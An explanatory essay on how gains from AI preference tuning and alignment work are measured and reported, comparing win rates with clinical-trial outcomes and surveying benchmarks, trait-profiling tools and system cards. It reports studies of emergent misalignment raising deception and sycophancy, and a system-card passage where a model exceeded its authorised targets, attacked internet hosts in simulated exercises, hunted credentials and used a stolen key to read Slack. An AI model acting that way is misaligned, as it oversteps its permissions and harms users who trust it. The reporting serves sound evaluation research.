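In the PARTNER trial, 179 patients received a replacement heart valve through a thin tube and 179 received standard care. Pairing each patient in one group with each patient in the other gives 32,041 pairs. The patient with the new valve won about 58% of them, lost 31% and tied 12%, for a win ratio of 1.87. Counting ties as half a win, as is usual in AI, would give a win rate of 63%.

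The ranking corrects a serious fault in the older method, which counts only the first event each patient has. Suppose one patient spends a night in hospital in the second month and recovers, while another has no trouble until the tenth month and then dies. The older method treats the first patient as the worse case because the event came sooner. The win ratio counts the survivor as the winner. In EMPEROR-Preserved, a large heart-failure trial, 148 patients died of cardiovascular causes after a hospital admission. The main analysis did not count these deaths, which made up about a third of all cardiovascular deaths in the trial.

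Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, criticise the method on several grounds. Their main example is TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve. The table shows which outcome decided each pair:

| Deciding outcome | Device wins | Device loses |
|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 |
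| Large improvement in quality of life | 6,516 | 2,128 |
| Total | 11,348 | 7,643 |

The win ratio was 1.48, but it leaves out the 11,634 pairs that tied. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss lowers the ratio to 1.28. Ajufo and colleagues prefer this version, called the win odds.

They also object that every win counts the same, whichever outcome decided it. Death comes first in the ranking, but when few patients die, outcomes lower down decide most pairs. In TRILUMINATE, 57% of the device's wins came from a quality-of-life questionnaire, and the device lost more pairs than it won on hospital admissions. The patients knew whether they had received the device, so some of the reported improvement may have been a placebo effect. The ranking was meant to stop less serious outcomes from dominating the result, but it did not, and readers can see this only because the trial reported the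 wins and losses for each outcome.

Another criticism is that a win ratio does not show how many patients benefit. In PARADISE-MI, a trial of a drug for heart-attack patients, the win ratio was 1.17. The treated patient won 15.8% of pairs, lost 13.5% and tied in the other 71%, so the difference between wins and losses was only 2.3 percentage points. Pocock and colleagues accept this point and recommend publishing that difference next to the ratio, overall and for each outcome. They reject the win odds, which they think give little insight.

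The objection about ties does not apply to AI win rates, since a win rate that counts a tie as half a win contains the same information as the win odds. AI win rates also avoid Hand's paradox, because they compare answers to the same prompt. But they have no declared ranking of outcomes. The judge decides separately for each prompt whether a false statement matters more than a dull style, and the instructions sometimes deliberately leave that choice open, as in Feuer and colleagues' second judging prompt.

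In an invented example, a judge prefers the new model's answer on 60 of 100 prompts. On 15 of those 60, only the new answer contains a factual error, and on 5 of the other 40, only the old answer does. If the evaluators had ranked factual errors above everything else, the 15 wins would become losses, the 5 losses would become wins, and the win rate would fall from 60% to 50%.

### What a percentage leaves out

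A failure rate that falls from 20% to 10% and one that falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 both show a relative reduction of 50%. The absolute reduction is 10 percentage points in the first case, or 1,000 fewer failures among 10,000 people, but only 0.01 percentage points in the second, or one fewer failure. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives a real example from breast-cancer screening, where the claim that screening cuts deaths from the disease by 25% can describe the same data as one fewer death per 1,000 women.

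The size of a relative change also depends on what the researcher counts. If a model's share of safe answers rises from 90% to 95%, safe answers increase by less than 6%, but unsafe ones fall by half. A change in win rate can be reported in even more ways. An increase from 50% to 60% is a gain of 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 20%, a 50% increase in the odds of winning (from 1 to 1.5), or a gain of about 70 points on the chess rating scale that public arenas use. All of these are correct, so a paper that reports only one can make the same result look modest or dramatic.

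Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarises a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, which combined 35 studies of how patients and health professionals read relative and absolute figures. People found a treatment more persuasive when they saw its relative effect rather than its absolute effect, by 0.66 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw the relative figure would be more persuaded than someone who saw the absolute one about 68% of the time. The relative figure also made the benefit seem larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, but did not improve understanding. Professionals were as susceptible as patients. None of the studies measured what people went on to do.

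*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a later review of research on the general public, reached the same conclusion. It reports strong evidence that relative figures make treatments seem more effective, although that rating rests on only two findings. It reports moderate to strong evidence that these figures change what people intend to do.

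In the newest study, *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) worked with the BBC to test real news readers on a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some read that eating mushrooms cut the risk by 50%, and others that it cut the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The researchers then asked 189 readers of the first version to guess the actual risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the truth, but at least half of these readers missed the higher figure by 11 or more. Readers of the second version were bound to do better because they only had to remember the numbers. They also found the story just as easy to understand and as interesting, which weakens the usual excuse for leaving absolute figures out.

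The median was probably accurate because of what people already know about ageing and memory. Few readers know how often a chatbot mishandles a conversation about suicide, so they would learn even less from a relative figure alone.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that an update had made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common in several areas related to mental health. The announcement gives much more than the headline figure:

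| Subject | Weekly users affected | Fall in unsatisfactory replies, real use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Satisfactory replies, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The second column shows how many users have such conversations. In every million weekly users, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 talk explicitly about suicidal plans or intent. But it does not show how often ChatGPT replied badly to them, which is the starting rate a reader needs to interpret the percentage reduction. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 100 in every million. The announcement is consistent with the old model mishandling 20 of those 100, in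 which case a 65% reduction leaves 7, or mishandling only 2, in which case it leaves fewer than 1.

The automated tests do have starting rates, so their reductions can also be given in percentage points. Unsatisfactory replies fell by 89% (65 points) in the test on psychosis and mania and by 61% (14 points) in the one on suicide and self-harm. The two results are much further apart in points than the percentage reductions suggest.

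OpenAI makes clear that these tests do not represent ordinary use. It built them from difficult cases, and the new ones from cases that its existing models handled poorly. This selection probably exaggerates the improvement, because prompts chosen for one model's failures tend to make the next model look better. The clinicians' ratings avoid some of the weaknesses of automated grading, and they show smaller improvements. But they compare the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the 39% and the 65% do not measure the same change. The clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

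On the same day, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's system card with before-and-after scores for 13 kinds of disallowed content. Twelve improved, but the share of acceptable replies about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, which may be noise. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The rise in invented answers is slightly larger than chance would usually produce with that many questions. The announcement mentions none of these worse results, but it links to the addendum. For this update, OpenAI roughly followed CONSORT by publishing all the components, including those that got worse, with their starting values.

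OpenAI's later announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes an update to detect signs of danger that build up over a long conversation. It reports that "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others, again on deliberately hard tests, but gives no starting rates. The 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, from 60% to 90%, or, if OpenAI meant percentage points, from 40% to 90%.

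### Limits of the comparison with medicine

A composite outcome has recorded components, such as bleeds and heart attacks, but a judge's preference has none until someone labels the answers. In that respect, a preference is closer to what medicine calls a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure, for example, often stands in for strokes. The main question about a surrogate is how well it predicts the outcome people care about, which publishing components does not show. The parallel is also imperfect, because users' preference may itself be the outcome people care about when a chatbot is meant to entertain.

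Trials also have safeguards that win-rate comparisons lack. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, stress that researchers should register a trial publicly before enrolling anyone, which makes it harder to drop an outcome that turns out badly. A team that tunes a language model can usually run several benchmarks and report only the best results. In a blinded trial, a good placebo has the same colour, shape and taste as the drug, so patients cannot tell which they have taken. An AI judge doesn't see the models' names, but the length and formatting of their answers can still affect its choice.

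Outcomes in a heart trial are also much easier to rank than changes in a chatbot's behaviour. Nearly everyone agrees that death is worse than a night in hospital, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should be warmer or blunter.

Medical researchers accept composite outcomes largely because patients are scarce and serious events are rare. A trial that needs another thousand patients may take years to find them. AI researchers can collect data much faster, so they have less reason to rely on a single combined score. To check whether a model has become worse at questions about medicines, they can send the old and new versions another thousand prompts the same day.

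## Methods for finding out what changed

To describe how a model's behaviour changed, researchers need labels for its answers. Labelling thousands by hand is slow, so they usually have language models do at least part of the work. The accuracy of the description then depends on how well those models recognise each behaviour.

### Counting behaviours from a fixed list

The simplest approach is to choose the behaviours in advance and measure how often a model shows each one before and after training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Most earlier work measured only the share of answers to a few standard questions that a judge considered misaligned. Like a win rate, that figure does not show which behaviours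 changed.

Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight behaviours. Both versions of a model answer about 400 prompts for each behaviour, ten times per prompt, except for prompts on the subject of the training data. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, score each answer for coherence and for the behaviour in question, with separate instructions for every behaviour. The researchers discard incoherent answers and calculate what share of the rest shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, deception, discrimination and hallucination they also leave out refusals, which contain nothing to check. They then compare the two rates:

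change = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

The denominator is the most that the behaviour's rate could have risen. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave deceptive answers to the deception prompts 70.3% of the time before training, so the rate could rise by at most 29.7 percentage points. Training raised it by an average of 12.3 points, and 12.3 divided by 29.7 is 0.41. The published score is 0.425 because the researchers do the division separately for each judge and training dataset before averaging.

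The formula can reverse the order of two changes. Abusive answers from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, rose by 17.3 points from a starting rate of 0.2%. That is more points than Gemma 4's rise in deception, but its score is lower, at 0.173. Domingues and colleagues also publish the starting rates and the changes in points, so readers can use whichever they prefer. The formula is awkward for improvements, because eliminating a behaviour that began at 70% would score −2.33, while eliminating one that began at 10% would score −0.11. Plain percentage points would be easier to read in a report on preference tuning, which often aims to make bad behaviour rarer.

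Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets. The data were deliberately harmful (incorrect legal advice, for instance), so the results do not describe preference tuning, but the procedure would suit any comparison of a model before and after training. Two of the models had similar average scores:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.587 | 0.408 |
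| Hostility to humans | 0.241 | 0.235 |
| Discrimination | 0.207 | 0.245 |
| Hallucination | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| Abusive content | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| Sycophancy | 0.116 | 0.223 |
| Dangerous content | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Average | 0.220 | 0.236 |

The averages differ slightly from the means of the rows because the researchers drop a behaviour when a dataset leaves fewer than 100 prompts for it. The two models are almost equally affected on average, but Gemma's deception score is much higher than Qwen's, while Qwen's scores for sycophancy and dangerous content are about twice Gemma's.

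Across all 104 trained models, the usual single rate tracked the size of the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with matching single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code raised the discrimination score by 0.18 and training on faulty mathematics raised the deception score by 0.31, yet both produced a single rate of zero. Part of this mismatch may arise because the single rates describe models after training, whereas the profiles describe how they changed.

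The same data partly support using a single number, because the eight behaviours mostly rose together. Domingues and colleagues calculated an effective number of dimensions of 1.63, where 1 would mean the behaviours always moved in step and 8 would mean they varied independently. But harmful training tends to make everything worse at once. Preference tuning can improve one behaviour and damage another, so its effects are probably harder to summarise in one number.

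To validate the judges, one person labelled 425 answers. On the answers kept for testing, each judge's agreement with the person averaged about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For deception, kappa was only 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on about 22 answers. Deception was also the behaviour that most often separated models with matching single rates, so the benchmark's most interesting result depends on some of its least reliable grading. The two judges agreed more closely with each other (0.80) than with the person, so they may share some mistakes, though the person could also be wrong.

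Each model was also trained only once on each dataset. The published 95% interval for Gemma 3 12B's average, 0.213 to 0.225, accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts, and the average from a second training run with a different seed could easily fall outside it.

### Comparing answers trait by trait

Some traits, such as politeness, are hard to count. It is easier to judge which of two answers is more polite than whether a single answer is polite. Feedback Forensics, the toolkit that Findeis and colleagues used to compare the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, relies on such comparisons. It uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare two answers to the same prompt on 40 traits. For each trait, the model picks the answer that shows more of it or marks the trait as not applicable.

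To learn what a set of human votes rewards, the researchers check whether the answer that shows more of the trait is also the one people chose. To describe a model, they check whether it is the one that model wrote. Both uses give the strength measure from the Maverick comparison:

strength = (matches − mismatches) / all pairs

Suppose 1,000 people each compare two answers, and one answer is more polite than the other in 400 of the pairs. If people choose the more polite answer in 260 of these pairs and the less polite one in 140, politeness has a strength of (260 − 140) / 1,000, or 0.12.

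Findeis and colleagues applied this to votes from the public arena in 2024 and to two other datasets, MultiPref and PRISM. MultiPref contains judgements by experts and non-experts on the same answers. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues later used to tune their models, focuses on controversial and value-laden conversations.

| Trait of the chosen answer | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
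| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| More factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

People favoured longer answers in all three datasets, which fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that models gave longer answers after tuning on PRISM. Politeness and ethical considerations were associated with winning in MultiPref and PRISM but made almost no difference in the arena. The same developer could therefore get noticeably different models depending on whose votes it trained on. But the datasets differ in their prompts as well as their voters, and someone who values politeness in a conversation about religion may not care about it in a request for code.

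MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison of raters, since they all judged the same pairs of responses. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the automated judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The automated judge favoured the same traits as people, but slightly more consistently.

Comparisons with GPT-4o on 500 prompts show that one company's models can change sharply between versions. GPT-5-Chat was wordier than GPT-4o, with a strength of 0.23, but GPT-5.1-Chat was far terser, at −0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question much more often than GPT-4o did (0.55), while its successor did so about as often as GPT-4o (−0.03). A developer who switched to the newer version in either family would have noticed the difference, regardless of the win rate between the two versions.

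Two of the researchers checked the method by labelling 101 pairs for ten traits without seeing Gemini's decisions. When both they and Gemini thought a trait applied, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average. Agreement was 95% for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The strengths for factual correctness in the table are therefore weak evidence about how much voters reward accuracy.

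Findeis and colleagues also repeated the model comparisons using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Gemini as the annotator. Where both annotators found a significant difference, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time, but some of the disagreements were large. Gemini rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite than GPT-4o, with a strength of 0.47, while Claude rated it as less polite, at −0.22. This may reflect bias towards a model's own family, or the two annotators may apply different criteria for politeness. A claim about a single trait therefore needs checking with a second annotator model from another company or with human annotators.

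This problem is worse when the annotator resembles the judge behind the win rate. If both mistake a confident falsehood for a fact, the win rate will rise and the profile will show an improvement in accuracy. Measures that do not depend on a language model's opinion, such as word counts and questions with known answers, are a useful check because they are not subject to that mistake.

Strength can also hide rare traits, because it divides by all pairs, even those where the trait does not apply. One answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 arena comparisons. Voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those, but the strength was only 0.005. Findeis and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that common traits matter more to most users, and their toolkit can also calculate an unweighted score. Anyone looking for uncommon but serious behaviour should use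 that score and read the pairs where the trait applies.

### Having a model propose the differences

A fixed list cannot reveal a behaviour that nobody put on it, such as an OpenAI model's fondness for goblins. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, therefore had a language model write the list. Their system compares two models in a loop:

1. GPT-4o reads a small sample of prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales on which they differ, such as from formal to friendly.
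2. Two cheaper models judge which answer is higher on each scale. They judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
3. The system drops any scale on which the judges rarely agree or the two models hardly differ.
4. It fits two statistical models to the remaining scores. One predicts which model wrote an answer, and the other predicts which answer people preferred. The researchers test both on new pairs.
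5. GPT-4o reads the pairs whose authorship was hardest to predict and looks for differences that it missed. The loop then repeats.

Dunlap and colleagues used this system to study why, in 2024, Llama 3 70B was about as popular in the public arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those two models did better on standard knowledge tests. They found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Together, the scales identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred 61% of the time. Chance would be 50% on both tasks.

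A list of ten traits that GPT-4o wrote in advance predicted which model had written a response only 72% of the time, but it predicted preferences equally well, at 61%. Searching for new differences therefore described the models better without explaining more of the votes. The effect of a trait also depended on the task. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts but with losing on science and programming prompts, where careful reasoning mattered most.

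The researchers validated the discovery step against an earlier study in which 200 people described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The system found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formal tone and lack of personal anecdotes. It missed that ChatGPT stuck closely to the literal question and sometimes made up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these differences because they are weaknesses of GPT models. Invented facts are among the most important differences for alignment research to detect.

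Repeated runs can also produce different scales. When Findeis and colleagues ran the system once on expert votes and once on non-expert votes about the same answers, the two lists had no scale name in common. They then gave it ten traits from their own tool, Feedback Forensics, and the two tools agreed on the direction of eight. These tests come from the makers of an alternative tool, but Dunlap and colleagues also acknowledge that the scales can change between runs. One remedy is to add the scales the system discovers to a fixed list, then measure every model on that list. For example, the system suggested "completeness" and "technical complexity", which the 40 traits in Feedback Forensics did not cover.

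### Looking at features inside the model

All these methods describe what a model writes, but it is also possible to examine the internal changes that lead it to write differently. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Many of the features in the dictionary correspond to a recognisable concept, such as flattery or computer code.

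Ordinary preference tuning spreads its changes through the whole model. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) confined them to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They froze two small Gemma 2 models and trained only an adapter, a small added component that turns those features up or down at one point in the network. They trained it on the UltraFeedback preference pairs using SimPO, the DPO variant. A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" features concerned formatting, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" features concerned ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety.

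Their first test measured how the adapter changed the mix of active features. In the second, they cancelled its changes to one group of features and recorded how much worse the model then did on the training objective. The last two rows express that loss as a share of everything the adapter had gained:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style features, share of those active | 19% → 50% | 12% → 42% |
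| Alignment features, share of those active | 23% → 13% | 19% → 9% |
| Gain lost without the changes to style features | 58% | 21% |
| Gain lost without the changes to alignment features | 1% | 6% |

In both models, the adapter relied more on formatting features than on features labelled as honesty or safety. The second test is stronger evidence than the first, because a feature can become more active without having any effect. In the larger model, though, the gap is much smaller, and most of the gain remained when either group of features was removed.

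Whether ordinary tuning works the same way is less certain, because the adapter changed the model in ways that ordinary tuning did not. On school mathematics, the larger model scored 76% before training, 78% after ordinary SimPO and 0% with the adapter. The labels are another weak point, since the automatic sorting agreed only moderately to well with manual sorting (correlations of 0.45 to 0.76). A reward model annotated the preference pairs, so the experiment shows which features help a model match that reward model's choices, which may differ from people's.

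Internal analysis could in principle reveal a change before it appears in any sampled answer. However, it can only find concepts that the dictionary contains and that someone has labelled correctly, so it can miss changes just as a fixed list of behaviours can.

### Reading conversations and auditing for failures

Reading transcripts is the least technical method, and it can catch changes that no one has named. But a reader's impressions are easy to overrule because, like those of OpenAI's expert testers in April 2025, they come without a rate or a margin of error.

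Automated behavioural audits extend this kind of testing to many more conversations. Researchers give a language model, the auditor, a behaviour to look for, such as encouraging someone to stop taking prescribed medicine. The auditor plays a user for many turns and tries another approach if the first one fails. Another model grades the conversations, and people read the worst of them. Running the same audit on the old and new versions of the tested model shows whether the behaviour has become easier to provoke.

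An audit is mainly useful for finding rare failures, because the auditor can steer every conversation towards them. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 1,000, a test with 400 ordinary prompts has a 67% chance of missing it. Testers would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. VibeCheck's first round of discovery covers only 20 pairs, so a behaviour found in one answer in a hundred has an 18% chance of appearing there.

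That steering makes it hard to estimate everyday risk from the results. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave worse replies about self-harm in OpenAI's simulated conversations but not in OpenAI's tests with real users. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users can also draw more flattery from a model than real people do.

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids both problems because it uses real conversations, but it can miss rare failures. A developer who wants a realistic rate and a search for the worst cases has to run both kinds of test.

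### Which changes caused the preference

Finding that a model has become wordier and more flattering does not show that people prefer it for those reasons. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that uses the letter "e" unusually often. This habit might reliably identify the model without affecting anyone's choice.

In one test, they compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems that both had solved correctly, using two language models as judges. The scales identified which model wrote an answer 97% of the time and predicted the judges' preference 73% of the time. But the judges preferred GPT-4o in 76% of cases, so always guessing GPT-4o would have been slightly more accurate. Any trait that distinguishes the more popular model will appear to predict preference, even if the judges chose that model for another reason.

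Traits also tend to occur together. In the arena data, Gemini usually labelled the same answers as more factually correct, more confident, longer and better formatted. Researchers can try to separate such traits with a regression, as Kirk and colleagues did with sycophancy and length, but this works poorly when the traits rarely vary independently, and it cannot account for a trait that nobody measured.

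Experiments can answer causal questions. Domingues and colleagues trained second copies of their models on good answers instead of harmful ones, using prompts that closely matched the originals for twelve of the thirteen datasets. The average score was 0.23 for the models trained on harmful answers and −0.02 for the copies, so the harmful answers caused the change in behaviour. Ferrao and colleagues showed that changes to style features caused much of the adapter's improvement on its training objective. Neither experiment tested why a person or a judge would prefer one answer to another.

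To find out how much a feature of the answers affects the win rate, researchers need to change the answers, as Feuer and colleagues did when they made some rude and others wrong. The same technique could explain a particular win rate. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons, and its answers contain more compliments than the old model's. An editor removes only the compliments, and the win rate falls to 55%. Because editing may itself make answers worse, the editor also rewrites the original answers with the compliments left in, and these win 59%. The compliments then account for about four points of the drop, and the editing for one.

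## What a report of an alignment gain should contain

Even when researchers know how a model's behaviour changed, their readers learn only what the paper reports. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues asked researchers to publish a breakdown of the overall score and the result for every test item, both of which most papers leave out.

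One program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by any feature expected or shown to affect performance. They also recommend that researchers explain how they combined the results into an overall score, and that benchmark designers label each item so that others can break down the results too. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers from leading AI venues fully reported their results.

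A report should include item-level results as well as any breakdown, so that other people can investigate questions the researchers didn't think of. The arena had published the answers from the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, so Findeis and colleagues could still describe the model after Meta had withdrawn it.

### Results for every prompt

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should, by default, publish data for each test item in a standard format. It introduces OpenEval, a public archive with 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items. Each record contains the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its answer and the score.

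The paper uses the archive to look for faulty items. For each question, it calculates the correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on the rest of the benchmark. One question in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, had a correlation of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones well. Others had correlations near zero or negative. When stronger models do worse on a question, the question may be ambiguous or its answer key may be wrong. The same check on a win-rate benchmark could find prompts on which the judge regularly prefers the weaker model.

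Another analysis looked at bAbI, an older test of simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, and found a pattern that can't be seen in the average scores. One group contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name, which the test wasn't meant to measure.

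For a win rate, an item-level record would also need the baseline's answer and the judge's verdict. With these, a reader could count the ties, calculate the margin of error and compare only answers of similar length. If two papers each compare a new method with GPT-4 Turbo on the same prompts and publish the answers, anyone can have a judge compare the two methods' answers directly, without retraining either model.

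### Tracing a score to its evidence

A reader also needs to know exactly what a score refers to. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose linking every published score to a path with five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the collection the result appeared in, the benchmark, the part of it that the researchers used, and the scoring rule. For example, if someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, the path shows that the figure is accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

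A report of a win rate should also name the judge and the baseline model, and state whether the figure is corrected for length.

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used or how long its answers could be. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside group had reported, the developers' results included none of these settings, and the outside groups' results included 17% of them on average. Some settings missing from the database may appear in the original reports.

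Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Where different organisations had published scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreements.

The system shows readers what is missing without giving grades. It presents this either in technical detail or in a plain summary for people such as regulators, who told the researchers they had little time to piece together technical results.

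### What developers' system cards report

Companies that release models already report many behaviours separately in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a launch. These reports can include declines that the launch announcement leaves out. In June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, and said their overall level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic also reported that answers to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of its own app. A business that uses the model with a different system prompt might not benefit from that fix, so it needs to know about the problem.

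On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model" and supports this with one test. When a task was difficult or impossible, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. In Astra's system card, published in September 2026, OpenAI warns that this result does not show that the model would respect every limit. The card also includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra went too far. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, so it might behave differently in a real system.

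The card's best example of detailed reporting is a simulation that replayed 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks with each model. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or above | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
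| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

OpenAI describes the first row as a 53% reduction and also gives the counts, so readers can see that there were about 7 fewer serious cases per 10,000 tasks. It also reports that one kind of misbehaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more common, and it describes four of Astra's serious cases. In one, the user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system.

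The card also handles answer length well. For a test of advice for health professionals, it gives each model's average answer length and its score before and after a correction for length. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and it scored 68.2 before the correction and 64.7 after. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, and it scored 64.1 before and 60.5 after. Astra's higher score therefore can't be a result of longer answers.

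OpenAI has kept this layout. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has separate sections on hallucinations, mental health and obeying restrictions, among other subjects. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section on one kind of deception.

Outsiders mostly lack the item-level data. OpenAI built its hardest safety tests from real users' conversations, and the Astra card gives scores for them without the conversations or the model's replies. Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' messages, but without this data outsiders cannot check the automated grading or see which answers got worse. The card also doesn't explain how OpenAI chose the four serious cases it describes out of 34.

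### Changes at the top and bottom of the range

An average can improve while the worst answers become worse. A shift function can show this. Researchers find the nine deciles of each model's scores, which are the values that divide the sorted scores into ten equal groups. They then subtract each of the old model's deciles from the matching one for the new model and plot the nine differences.

The method comes from statistics, and other sciences use it. Rousselet, Husk and colleagues (2009) used it in *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces* to compare younger and older people, with margins of error adjusted for nine simultaneous comparisons. A flat line means that the scores changed by the same amount throughout the range. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* explains that a slope indicates a change in how spread out the scores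 are. *Risk factors for childhood obesity* points out that a line that starts at zero and then rises means that only the upper part of the range differs.

Here are five points from an invented comparison of two models, with answers scored from 0 to 100:

| | 10th percentile | 30th | Median | 70th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 58 | 68 | 76 | 86 |
| New model | 31 | 57 | 72 | 80 | 89 |
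| Change | −9 | −1 | +4 | +4 | +3 |

The typical answer improved by 4 points, but the cutoff for the worst tenth fell by 9. A simpler measure is the tail ratio, which Del Giudice (2023) mentions in *Relative density clouds* as a way to compare two groups at the extremes. If 5% of the old answers and 9% of the new ones score below 30, the ratio is 1.8.

A shift function does not match scores by prompt, so the new model's worst answers may be to different prompts from the old model's. Researchers can show how scores changed on individual prompts by subtracting the old score from the new one for each prompt and reporting the deciles of those differences.

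Both versions need scores that vary meaningfully. Sood's small judge gave most answers the same score, so most of the nine deciles would have been identical. A shift function is more useful for answer length or the share of checklist items that an answer satisfies.

Deciles also cannot show very rare failures. Eleven dangerous answers out of 2,000 are about half a percent of the total, while the lowest decile marks off the worst 10%. Researchers should therefore define a severe failure in advance, have people read every answer that might qualify, and publish how many they found and how many answers they tested.

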